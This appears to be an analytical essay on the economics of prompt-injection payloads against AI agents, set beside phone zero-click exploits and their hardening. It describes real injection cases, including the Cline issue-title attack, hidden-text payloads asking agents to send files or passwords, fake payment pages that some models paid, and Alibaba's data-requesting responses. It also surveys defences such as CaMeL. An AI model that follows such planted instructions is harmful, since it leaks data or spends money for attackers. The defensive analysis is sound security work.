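Public contests shorten the life of the payloads they collect. Gray Swan gives each developer the payloads that worked on its models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest in June, July and August of that year. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest that added attacks to public benchmarks as contestants submitted them. The organisers of the 2025 injection contest were more cautious and published only 95 payloads, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model.

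An attacker who keeps a payload secret and uses it rarely could avoid much of this. A vendor that sees a payload in a live attack could block its wording within days. However, Microsoft took months to fix the Copilot Studio and EchoLeak flaws, which researchers had reported privately. RAND studied how long exploits last, but there appears to be no comparable study of criminals' payloads.

### Cheap text and scarce methods

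A short-lived payload can still be a worthwhile investment. RAND's figures imply that a typical exploit cost about $12 in labour for each day it stayed secret. At the salary RAND assumed, the seven hours of attempts against Opus 4.5 would cost about $480. A payload that took that long to find would match the exploit's daily cost if it lasted 40 days. This estimate excludes the work of learning about the target, which would raise the cost, and automated search, which could lower it.

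Given the same figures, a buyer has little reason to pay much for a single payload. If a competent attacker can replace it in a day, its price cannot rise far above the cost of that day's work. Most payloads therefore resemble phishing text more than phone exploits. Attackers can write them in ordinary language, send them in large numbers and reword them when a filter starts blocking them.

Payloads against the best-defended agents are harder to classify. In about 12,000 attempts, contestants failed to beat Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scored scenarios. The few payloads that beat it in the other scenarios also worked widely on other models. These payloads resemble scarce exploits, but they are still text, and their makers can lose the use of them the first time a developer reads them.

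An attacker with a large budget would do better to invest in ways to produce new payloads after each fix, such as a good automated search, an accurate copy of a valuable target, or a person as skilled as the contestant who wrote the simulation template. These will matter more if developers keep lowering success rates, because fewer attackers will be able to find a replacement payload in an afternoon.

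## Are attackers already buying or using such payloads?

Criminals can already rent software that writes injection payloads. In July 2026, *Notes from Underground*, by the email security company Proofpoint, described tools that sellers were advertising on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. Proofpoint found tools for making payloads in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages.

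The email tool writes its instructions in white text on a white background, which a mail agent can read but the recipient can't see. The PDF tool produced an ordinary-looking non-disclosure agreement with a hidden instruction to send every spreadsheet to an email address. None of the scanners on VirusTotal flagged the file, because it contained nothing harmful except the text. However, Proofpoint thought it debatable whether an agent would act on text where the tool had put it.

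The calendar tool relies on calendars that add invitations before the recipient accepts them. Its payload looks like a meeting agenda but contains instructions for any agent that summarises it to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions. Sellers also planned to put payloads in web adverts. One sample, which ended with "Don't let me down", was hidden in an image description and contained a request for passwords stored on the user's computer.

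These tools mostly package tricks that researchers had already published. Proofpoint does not report how often the payloads work or how many people subscribe. None of the adverts it describes offers what an attacker would need against a well-defended agent, such as an automated search or a copy of the target. The lowest-priced subscription costs $1,800 a year, about 6% of RAND's estimate of the labour cost of a typical exploit.

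Proofpoint had not seen criminals use hidden-text injection regularly or at scale. It speculated that criminals have too little incentive to change methods while attacks on people still work so well, which fits the reluctance Allodi and colleagues described. Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks, so it has no obvious reason to play down their use.

Sellers of ordinary zero-days ask for far more. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) reports adverts from May 2026 for a WordPress exploit at $105,000 and an exploit for Microsoft's Exchange mail server at $200,000. The WordPress exploit supposedly worked without a password or any user action. But *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* rates forum listings as weaker evidence of real prices than even brokers' public offers, and the same caution applies to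 the $150 subscriptions.

### What AI companies pay for reported flaws

AI companies have paid researchers small sums for working injection attacks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic paid Aonan Guan $100 for his attack on Claude Code Security Review, although it rated the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10. GitHub first dismissed his attack on Copilot Agent as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid him $500 in March 2026. The amount Google paid for the Gemini attack is not public.

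In the same month, OpenAI opened a bounty programme that covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent. To qualify, the text must make the agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time. A payload that worked 10% of the time would earn no bounty, but a criminal might still profit by sending it to enough agents.

Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, which summarises a SecurityWeek article, puts the top reward at $7,500. To earn it, a researcher must report a severe problem that occurs consistently and recommend clear steps for addressing it. OpenAI may transfer reports to its separate programme for security flaws, so it might pay more than $7,500 for an attack involving injection.

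These sums are much smaller than Apple's $2 million bounty for a zero-click attack on an iPhone, but they don't measure what compromising an agent is worth to an attacker. A company that paid well for every working payload might never stop paying, because fixing one does not remove the underlying weakness. Gray Swan's contestants found 8,648 successful attacks in three weeks, which would have cost more than $4 million at $500 each.

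Researchers have earned more for exploits that attack the software around a model. Pwn2Own is a contest in which Trend Micro pays for new exploits against chosen products, and coding agents were among the targets in Berlin in May 2026. Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs won $20,000 for an exploit against OpenAI's Codex, according to thenote.app's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). That was close to the first day's average of about $21,800, based on the $523,000 that Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, reports the organisers paid for 24 zero-days that day.

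Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reports that Tsuji's exploit used an "external control" flaw to run code on the computer. The term usually means that a program lets outsiders control something they shouldn't, such as which file it opens. Two other teams broke into Claude Code, but with flaws the organisers already knew about. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) traced the weaknesses in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to the same causes, including developer tools with too much power. Sellers can't charge much for a flaw that several people can find.

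The Next Web links the missing public advisories about Guan's attacks to the lack of an established framework for disclosing such flaws, which come partly from how a model behaves and not just from coding mistakes. The public record therefore probably understates how many working attacks researchers have sold or given to AI companies.

### No known offers from exploit brokers

No exploit broker is known to have publicly offered money for an attack on an AI agent. This is weak evidence about private demand, because brokers' public price lists are often out of date. But the offers from one broker, Advanced Security Solutions, were recent. It opened in August 2025, the month Zenity demonstrated its agent attacks at Black Hat, and its reported offers were for phone and browser exploits.

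Brokers may also have little use for payloads, which are hard to keep exclusive. An exploit like Tsuji's would suit a broker better because it depends on a particular software flaw.

### Injections on public web pages

Attackers can plant payloads on web pages and wait for an AI system to read them. Payloads on public pages are easier to study than those in private email. In April 2026, Google (2026) published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages.

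Google first looked for common phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Many of the matches were articles about prompt injection, so it used Gemini to judge whether the suspicious text belonged to the page's subject. People then checked the results.

Most of the injections were not attempts at serious crime. Some were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Others asked AI systems to recommend a business or leave the site alone, and one sent them to a second page that never finished loading. A small number tried to steal data, and several tried to delete files on the user's computer, but Google considered these attempts crude. It found no significant number of advanced attacks, such as those using data-theft prompts researchers published in 2025.

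Google reported that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the number of pages involved, so the increase may represent very few attacks. Google expects more attacks because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using AI to reduce their costs.

Google's search could have missed payloads because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. It also contains no email or support tickets, which are among the main ways to reach an unattended agent. A spy agency with an expensive payload would probably send it to a few chosen inboxes, where a search of the web could not find it.

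A search that starts with well-known phrases is also more likely to find crude payloads. Google's method would probably have missed the EchoLeak payload, even on a public page, because it avoided such phrases.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* used a similar method on about half of the archive's October 2025 snapshot. It found injections on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 124,000. The sites' own operators placed about 81% of the injections. Only 220, less than 2%, came from users posting on forums, blogs or social media, which are the clearest cases of someone planting text on another person's site.

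The researchers found more examples through two services that scan internet-connected computers, bringing the total to 15,387. Of these, 95% came from 54 templates, the most common of which was an instruction to return random numbers. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections, smaller models complied up to 8% of the time if they received the page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure.

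Security companies have found more determined attempts. In March 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, described a page that advertised military glasses with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advert. This is closer to an attack on an unattended agent than most web injections are, because an advertising platform may check pages automatically.

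The scammer labelled the attempts "Layer 1" and so on, and repeated much the same message, hidden in different ways. That suggests someone working through a list of known tricks, which takes some effort but no new research. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such a page had fooled a working ad-review system.

The most common aim of the injections in Unit 42's data, at 28.6%, was to make an AI produce irrelevant output. One site carried an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Another 14.2% were meant to destroy data. Unit 42 rated these as critical because of the damage they would do if they worked, so the rating does not mean that any did.

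*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten payloads that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. Some don't look like serious attacks, such as one that asks for a poem about corn and another that inserts the word "cows". A third asks for a secret key but tells the AI not to reveal "the flag". In hacking competitions, a flag is hidden text that players have to find, so this page may have been part of a puzzle.

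Sewani argues that templates shared between sites suggest organised tooling. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* offers a simpler possibility, that attackers may be copying the few familiar phrases that account for most web injections. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint findings and notes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

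A later count shows a much faster rise. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point detected about five times as many indirect injections in May 2026 as in March. They made up almost 1% of the prompts it observed. If the count includes jokes and site owners' notices, much of the increase could come from AI systems reading more web pages.

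### Attempts to make agents pay

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns by scammers. In the first, a fake documentation page for programmers contained hidden text saying that a $3 licence key was needed to fix an error. The page gave a card payment link and a cryptocurrency wallet address.

The page showed the same payment options to human visitors, so the scammer could profit from either a person or an agent. Adding the hidden text to a scam page would have taken little effort, much like adding a payload to a phishing email.

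Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could browse the web and make payments, using 26 models in turn. Four models paid: two from Meta's Llama family, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used no real money, and the researchers set no spending limit.

The scammer's wallet had received real payments, but for larger amounts than the page requested. Zscaler suggests that they came from earlier scams. The wallet's records do not prove that an agent lost money, but they do not rule it out either, because card payments would not appear there.

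The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the campaigns caused financial losses. The OECD labels that description AI-generated, and Zscaler's own account does not support the claim of losses.

Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the scammer may have chosen small amounts to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. But small payments require many victims. An attacker would need 10,000 payments of $3 to recover the $30,000 labour cost of RAND's typical exploit.

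The second campaign used a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text presented the fake address to AI systems as the official one. In Zscaler's tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake address in one set-up, but no model did when it could also see the real site.

Unit 42 and Sewani both describe the same website, which has a page with instructions for an AI to send $5,000 through PayPal. Neither reports that any agent sent the money. Unit 42 and Zscaler also both list the same site selling running shoes. Adding the companies' findings together would therefore count some attempts twice.

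The Next Web reports a much larger loss, in which attackers altered the memory of a company's purchasing agent so that it would approve orders of up to $500,000, when its real limit was $10,000. The agent then approved $5 million in fraudulent orders. The article calls the case "documented" but does not name the company or say who investigated it, so it is not yet good evidence of a real loss.

### The attack on Cline

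The clearest real attack on an agent that strangers could trigger happened in early 2026 and involved Cline, an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up a bot, based on Anthropic's Claude, to answer new issues on the project's GitHub page. The bot could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue.

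The bot's prompt included the title of each issue. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could use a title to tell Claude to install a "helper tool" before continuing with its work. The installation ran a script of the attacker's choosing. Khan tried this on a copy of the project, and Claude followed the instruction in every test.

The model was Claude Opus 4.5, which had resisted 99.5% of the attempts in Gray Swan's contest. Khan's payload probably worked so well because coding agents install missing tools all the time. It did not require the model to do anything that looked harmful.

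The bot did not have the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, but a separate nightly workflow did. The two shared a cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time. An attacker could fill the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, which would make GitHub discard the genuine files, and then add false ones. When the nightly workflow loaded the false files, the attacker could use them to steal its credentials. Khan had already released a free tool, Cacheract, that automated the attack on the cache.

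Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used public GitHub records to reconstruct what happened next:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw to Cline privately, but gets no useful reply |
| 2 January | Khan's test payloads are visible in his public copy of the project |
| 28 January | Someone using the name "glthub-actions" opens an issue on the real project with a payload copied from Khan's tests |
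| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the bot about 30 minutes later |
| 10 February | An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to have working Cline credentials |
| 17 February | Someone uses a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool |

Cline had tried to cancel its credentials after Khan's article appeared. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that Cline deleted the wrong one, so the stolen credential still worked. The altered version stayed available for about eight hours.

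This attack needed very little development. The attacker copied a two-sentence payload and posted it 12 minutes after making their own copy of the project. Khan found signs that they had also used Cacheract. Whoever ran the account had attacked another company's test project the day before, using a trick that involved no AI. Finding the flaw took Khan's expertise, but the security company Aikido had already publicly described the same kind of mistake.

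Bargury is highly confident that the attacker got in through the bot. Khan wrote that the bot was the most obvious route but that he could not be sure. The attacker's scripts are gone, so the doubt is hard to settle.

The altered version installed OpenClaw, a genuine AI agent, without asking the user. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites about 4,000 downloads. That is plausible, because the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* gives the altered tool's usual rate as about 90,000 downloads a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours. But one developer or automated system may download a package several times, so fewer computers may have been affected.

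Cline found no malicious code in the altered version and no evidence that anyone's data had leaked. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug-bounty hunter giving a demonstration. The break-in is not evidence that a criminal made money from an injection, but the attacker could have used the same credential to distribute software that stole passwords.

The hidden crash report that Nakibly and Babo found in Google's Gemini CLI project in July 2026 was better tailored to its target, but the attacker could probably have learned most of the necessary details from the project's public files. Both attacks on GitHub required far less work than a zero-click phone exploit.

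### An injection from a cloud provider

The newest case involves an established company, Alibaba. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (December 2026) reported that the company's cloud service had been sending instructions to its customers' AI agents. A developer in China noticed that ordinary requests made through Alibaba's command-line tool returned a long block of English text instead of the normal answer.

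The text told the agent to send back the user's login name, email address and public IP address. It also told the agent to report its AI model, task, instructions and tools. None of this was related to the developer's requests.

Alibaba confirmed that it had sent the text. It said the responses were a security measure to separate suspicious automated traffic from normal use, and that a high rate of requests from an agent had triggered them. This account does not fully explain the developer's finding that a single request could produce the text if it carried the tool's exact identifier. Alibaba said it would no longer send such measures as prompts.

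There is no evidence that any agent sent the information, and Alibaba has not said whether it received any. Like Alibaba's text, about 3,000 of the injections in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* tried to identify AI bots. Alibaba did not have to find a flaw or a way to deliver the text, because the agents had contacted its servers and were waiting for an answer.

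## Did hardening phones stop zero-click attacks, and can agents be hardened the same way?

Apple's main defence against iMessage attacks is BlastDoor, which it introduced with iOS 14 in September 2020. BlastDoor unpacks incoming messages in a process with almost no access to files, the network or other programs, so an attacker who takes it over needs another exploit to reach the rest of the phone. Apple wrote most of BlastDoor in Swift, a language that prevents most memory errors.

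Groß studied the new system for Project Zero in early 2021 and found that the same release also limits how quickly an attacker can retry. Each time a message crashes one of the protected services, the phone waits longer before restarting it, up to 20 minutes. The attack on the Pixel 9 needed a lucky guess, but the attacker could try again every three seconds. With Apple's delays, a similar series of guesses could take hours.

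BlastDoor probably stopped KISMET, NSO's 2020 exploit. NSO then found that iMessage still handled GIFs outside BlastDoor, and used that gap for its FORCEDENTRY exploit. In response, Apple limited which image formats a file disguised as a GIF could use in iOS 14.8.1, and moved all GIF handling inside BlastDoor in iOS 15.

These changes closed one route, but the attacks continued. In April 2023 Citizen Lab reported that NSO's customers had used at least three zero-click chains against iOS 15 and iOS 16 during the previous year. BLASTPASS followed in September 2023 and probably included an escape from BlastDoor.

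### Turning features off

Lockdown Mode, which Apple announced in July 2022, reduces attack surface by disabling features. Adorno (2026) reports in *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* that it blocks most types of message attachment, link previews, some web technologies, and FaceTime calls from anyone the user has not called in the past 30 days. Apple recommends the mode only for people who may be personal targets of a sophisticated attack.

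In 2022, some people who had switched on Lockdown Mode saw warnings when NSO's customers tried a zero-click exploit that began with HomeKit. Citizen Lab saw no successful use of that exploit against a phone in Lockdown Mode, though it thought NSO might later have found a way to suppress the warnings. The Coruna kit, which passed from a surveillance company's customer to criminals, quits if the mode is on, according to MacRumors (2026). TidBITS (2026) reported that Apple has said the mode also blocks DarkSword.

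In its latest known statement on the subject, Apple told TechCrunch in March 2026 that it knew of no successful spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) repeated in August that Apple had yet to see such a case. Apple can count only the attacks it detects, and it does not publish how many people use the mode. Still, people who turn it on are unusually likely to be targets, so four years without a known infection is good evidence that it works.

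In November 2026 researchers showed that Lockdown Mode can fail. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) describes a video by Calif, an international security team, in which a malicious PDF takes over an iPhone 18 Pro with the mode turned on. The exploit survived an update to iOS 27.2, but it is unclear whether the attack would also work on a phone that already had the update.

The PDF arrived by AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files to nearby devices, and the victim had to accept it, so the demonstration was a one-click attack. It would be awkward to carry out on a stranger, because an iPhone by default takes AirDrop files only from contacts. Stefan Esser, a member of the team, called Apple's statements about Lockdown Mode mostly marketing, but said the mode can turn zero-click exploits into one-click exploits. That is a large improvement for a target as wary as Ahmed Mansoor.

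### Memory with tags

BlastDoor and Lockdown Mode limit what an attacker can reach but leave the flaws in place. Memory Integrity Enforcement, which Apple introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, is meant to make the flaws useless to attackers.

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains that the phone marks each piece of memory with a secret tag when a program reserves it. A later request to read or change the memory must carry the same tag, or the processor blocks it and the phone can shut the program down. Neighbouring pieces have different tags, so a program that writes past the end of one piece fails as soon as it reaches the next. The phone also changes the tag when it reuses memory, which stops attacks that rely on an out-of-date reference. Because checking tags takes time, Apple uses them mainly for small pieces and separates different kinds of data by other means.

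FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS both began by writing past the end of reserved memory, a mistake that memory tags are designed to catch. Exploit developers can normally replace one memory flaw with another, but when Apple's own attack team tried to adapt real exploit chains to the new system, it could not rebuild any of them, even with new flaws. So many steps failed that an attacker would have had to start again.

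The defence does not catch an overflow that stays within a single piece of memory, although Apple calls such flaws extremely rare. The tags need a recent chip, so older iPhones lack them. The tags also do not prevent attacks that involve no memory error, such as FORCEDENTRY's sandbox escape.

Calif got past the system on a Mac in May 2026, though Apple had spent five years on the defence. A researcher found the flaws on 25 April with help from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. But the exploit started from an ordinary user account, so it could serve only as a later stage of a remote attack. Apple fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6, according to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*.

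The team moved to iPhones that autumn. Calif's *iPhone* (2026) presents several videos from a conference in Paris but gives no technical details. MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert* reports that the attacks used a PDF sent by iMessage or Signal. Calif labels the Signal attack one-click but doesn't label the iMessage attack. Esser told the German site Heise that the November attack also bypassed memory tagging, which protects the phone's PDF viewer only in Lockdown Mode.

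### WhatsApp's strict settings

On 27 January 2026, WhatsApp (2026) announced Strict Account Settings, an optional mode that resembles Lockdown Mode. It blocks attachments and media from people outside the user's contacts. MacRumors' *WhatsApp Launches Strict Account Settings for High-Risk Users* (2026) adds that the mode limits who can add the user to groups. A stranger would then have to get into the target's contacts, or take over a contact's account, to send a malicious image.

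No one has yet published evidence of how well the settings work. They might not have stopped the 2025 WhatsApp attack, because its malicious image came from a web address rather than as an attachment.

WhatsApp has also rebuilt some of its own code. Meta (2026) describes a new library, written in the memory-safe language Rust, that checks whether media files are safe to pass on. This protects users without requiring them to change any settings. But the phone's own image decoders still process the picture, and a file can pass WhatsApp's checks and still exploit a flaw unknown to Meta.

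### Higher prices, but not fewer victims

When Apple announced Lockdown Mode, Citizen Lab's director predicted that it would "increase costs for spyware firms" (Fortune, 2022). Prices did rise, and Crowdfense more than doubled its top offer for a zero-click iPhone attack between 2019 and 2024. Each defence also gave attackers more work. BlastDoor added a sandbox they had to escape, and the delays after a crash made guessing impractical.

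The price lists cannshow how much of the increase came from hardening, because demand and competition among brokers also changed. Zerodium's one-click iPhone price fell in 2019 when more researchers began selling exploits, even though iPhones were not becoming easier to attack. Crowdfense's list has not changed since 2024, so it does not reflect any effect of memory tagging.

AI may now be lowering the cost of developing exploits. Rechsteiner reports that Calif has access to an unreleased OpenAI model for security work and, according to a talk by the team, can use it to create attacks within hours that need at most one click. A team of experts with such a model is not typical, and Calif gives its findings to Apple. But if spyware vendors get similar help, the labour cost of an exploit could fall even as phones become harder to attack.

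Attacks have not ended. In October 2026 Apple fixed 286 flaws in iOS and macOS 27.2. Kovacs (2026), in *iOS, macOS 27.2 Patch 286 Bugs*, reports that Apple also sent older iPhones a fix for a CoreGraphics flaw that attackers had already used. CoreGraphics is the graphics library that contained the FORCEDENTRY flaw five years earlier.

The claim that hardening concentrates attacks on a few valuable targets is only partly right, though it does fit the newest exploits. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.3 and iPadOS 26.3* reports that one flaw may have been used against "specific targeted individuals" on versions before iOS 26. An exploit vendor with a working zero-click chain for current iPhones also has strong reason to use it sparingly.

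Older exploits, however, have spread to criminals. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) covers a security report in which criminals account for most detections of sophisticated iPhone spyware, and their victims are ordinary users. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now warned in CyberScoop that such exploits spread beyond their original buyers and that DarkSword had leaked online "for any criminal to use".

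Many of these victims could have installed a fix. Apple first shipped the fixes for DarkSword in 2025, but TidBITS notes that many people stayed on iOS 18 because they disliked the look of its successor. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026) records that on 1 April 2026 the company made the fixes available to more phones still running iOS 18. Until then, hardening had protected people who updated, while the rest remained exposed to exploits that had become cheap.

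Even government spyware attacks may not be becoming more selective. In August 2026, Apple users in 110 countries received warnings of suspected spyware, and TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026) reports that a researcher identified another, unrelated round of attacks on 30 October. Apple may have become better at noticing attacks. The trend is hard to judge because Apple does not publish how many people it warns.

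### The same defences for agents

Most of the phone defences have a counterpart for AI agents. Each one takes away something that the operator may want.

| On a phone | For an agent | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp blocks strangers' attachments | The agent ignores unknown senders | Automatic replies to new customers |
| BlastDoor parses messages in a sandbox | A model without tools reads the message | Tasks that need the full text to decide the next step |
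| Lockdown Mode turns features off | Software forbids certain actions after the agent has read outside text | Some of the agent's usefulness |
| The user must accept a file | A person approves payments and outgoing data | Work with nobody present |

Blocking unknown senders is the simplest defense, but an agent that answers a public support address can't do that. Even an agent that accepts mail only from known suppliers could receive a payload from a supplier's hijacked mailbox.

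Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, is a rough guide to setting fixed limits. Under the rule, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with outsiders. Zenity's replica of the McKinsey agent had all three. Its operator could have protected it from that attack by letting it look up customers and draft replies for an employee to send, or by letting it reply freely using only public information.

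Fixed limits are ordinary software, so they can contain mistakes. In EchoLeak and SalesBleed, for example, data got out through gaps in Microsoft's and Salesforce's filters. But a vendor can fix such gaps without changing the model.

Requiring human approval turns a zero-click attack into a one-click attack, as Lockdown Mode can do on a phone. The attack's chance of success then depends on how often people approve malicious requests. If an employee sees 200 harmless requests a day and approves 95% of malicious ones out of habit, the approval step stops only one attack in 20. Approval works better for rare, recognisable actions, such as a payment to a new account, and when the employee sees the actual recipient and amount instead of the agent's description of them.

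### A plan that the message cannot change

A model without tools is the closest equivalent to BlastDoor. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models, one that can act but never sees untrusted text and one that reads the text but cannot act. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a more complete version of this idea from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and the Swiss university ETH Zurich.

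Suppose a shop wants an agent to answer emails about deliveries. CaMeL gives the shop's instruction, but not the customer's email, to a planning model. The planner writes a short program:

1. Ask the reading model for the order number in the email.
2. Look up that order.
3. Send the delivery date to the address that the email came from.

Ordinary software, called an interpreter, then runs the program. The reading model receives the email but has no tools, and it must return its answer in the format the program specifies, here a number. If the email contains an instruction to send out the whole customer file, the reading model may well be fooled, but the program has no step for sending the file and the reading model cannot add one.

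The attacker can still interfere with the data. An email could give the number of somebody else's order, and the program would look it up and send the details to the wrong person. Fixing the plan in advance does not prevent this, because the program still follows only the steps the shop asked for.

CaMeL therefore attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may see it. Before the interpreter uses a tool, it checks these records against rules the operator has written. One rule might allow order details to go only to the customer who placed the order. The interpreter would find that the recipient was not allowed to see the details, and would stop or ask a person. No language model makes this decision, so it does not matter how persuasive the email was.

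The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. With its security guarantees in force, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, up from 67% for an early version. An undefended system completed 84%. At 1,000 requests a day, that seven-point gap would leave staff 70 more requests to handle. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

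CaMeL's guarantee is limited to what its rules cover, so if they let an agent email anyone, CaMeL will not stop it from emailing an attacker. A payload can also make the reading model return a false summary, which could mislead a person even though no tool does anything forbidden. The design also does not fit some jobs. For example, an agent that has to carry out whatever a customer's email requests cannot plan its work before reading the email.

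Later work shows how much harder this is when an agent operates a computer screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (January 2026), Foerster and colleagues had a planner write out the whole task in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. On a standard test, their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models. The researchers also found a new attack, in which a malicious page changes its appearance so that the agent takes a permitted branch at the wrong time.

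Separation also fails when the separated parts share something, as Cline's issue-reading bot and its publishing workflow shared a cache.

### Repairing a parser and repairing a reader

The history of phone hardening may be a poor guide to hardening agents because parsers differ from language models. An image decoder has a written specification. Programmers can reject files that violate it, fix a faulty calculation, or rewrite the decoder in a language that prevents most memory errors, all without changing how genuine pictures look. They can also drop an obscure format if it causes too much trouble.

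A language model has no specification that separates safe text from dangerous text. The same email saying "please send future invoices to our new accountant" and giving an address could be a routine request or the start of a fraud. Ignoring every request in incoming mail would protect a model from payloads, but it would also make the model useless as a support agent. Training has lowered attackers' success rates without removing this ambiguity.

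This objection applies only to defences that try to stop the model from being fooled. BlastDoor was useful even when its parsers had flaws, because an attacker who took one over gained little. An agent's operator can likewise accept that the model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, and make sure the surrounding software doesn't let it do much harm.

An attacker's expected gain depends as much on what the agent is permitted to do as on how often the payload persuades it. In the earlier comparison with phishing, if tighter permissions cut an agent's value to the attacker from that of five phishing victims to a fifth of one victim, the expected gain would fall as much as if the payload's success rate dropped from 10% to 0.4%.

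The weakness of this reply is that agents often need the permissions an attacker would exploit. A company can block its delivery agent from exporting the customer file without making the agent less useful, but a refund agent has to be able to make refunds, and an attacker who wants one may need only a convincing email. Limiting the amount would reduce the loss, but someone or something would still have to interpret the request to decide who deserves the money.

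### What a payload would be worth

If agents' interpretation of input remains the weak point and operators keep granting broad permissions, working payloads should stay cheap because attackers can easily replace them. Better-trained models would raise prices by making payloads harder to replace. An increase in the value of agents would not raise prices on its own, because it would attract more people to write payloads as well as more people to buy them.

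Where operators restrict permissions well, a payload alone should be worth almost nothing, because the hijacked model cannot do anything the attacker wants. The attacker would also need a flaw in the interpreter, the rules or the filters, and the payload and flaw together would resemble a full exploit chain on a phone. Such a flaw could sell for a high price, because it is harder to replace than a payload, which can simply be reworded, and the text of the message may not reveal it. If the vendor runs the agent, the maximum price would still be lower than for a comparable phone exploit, since one repair on the vendor's servers would protect every customer.
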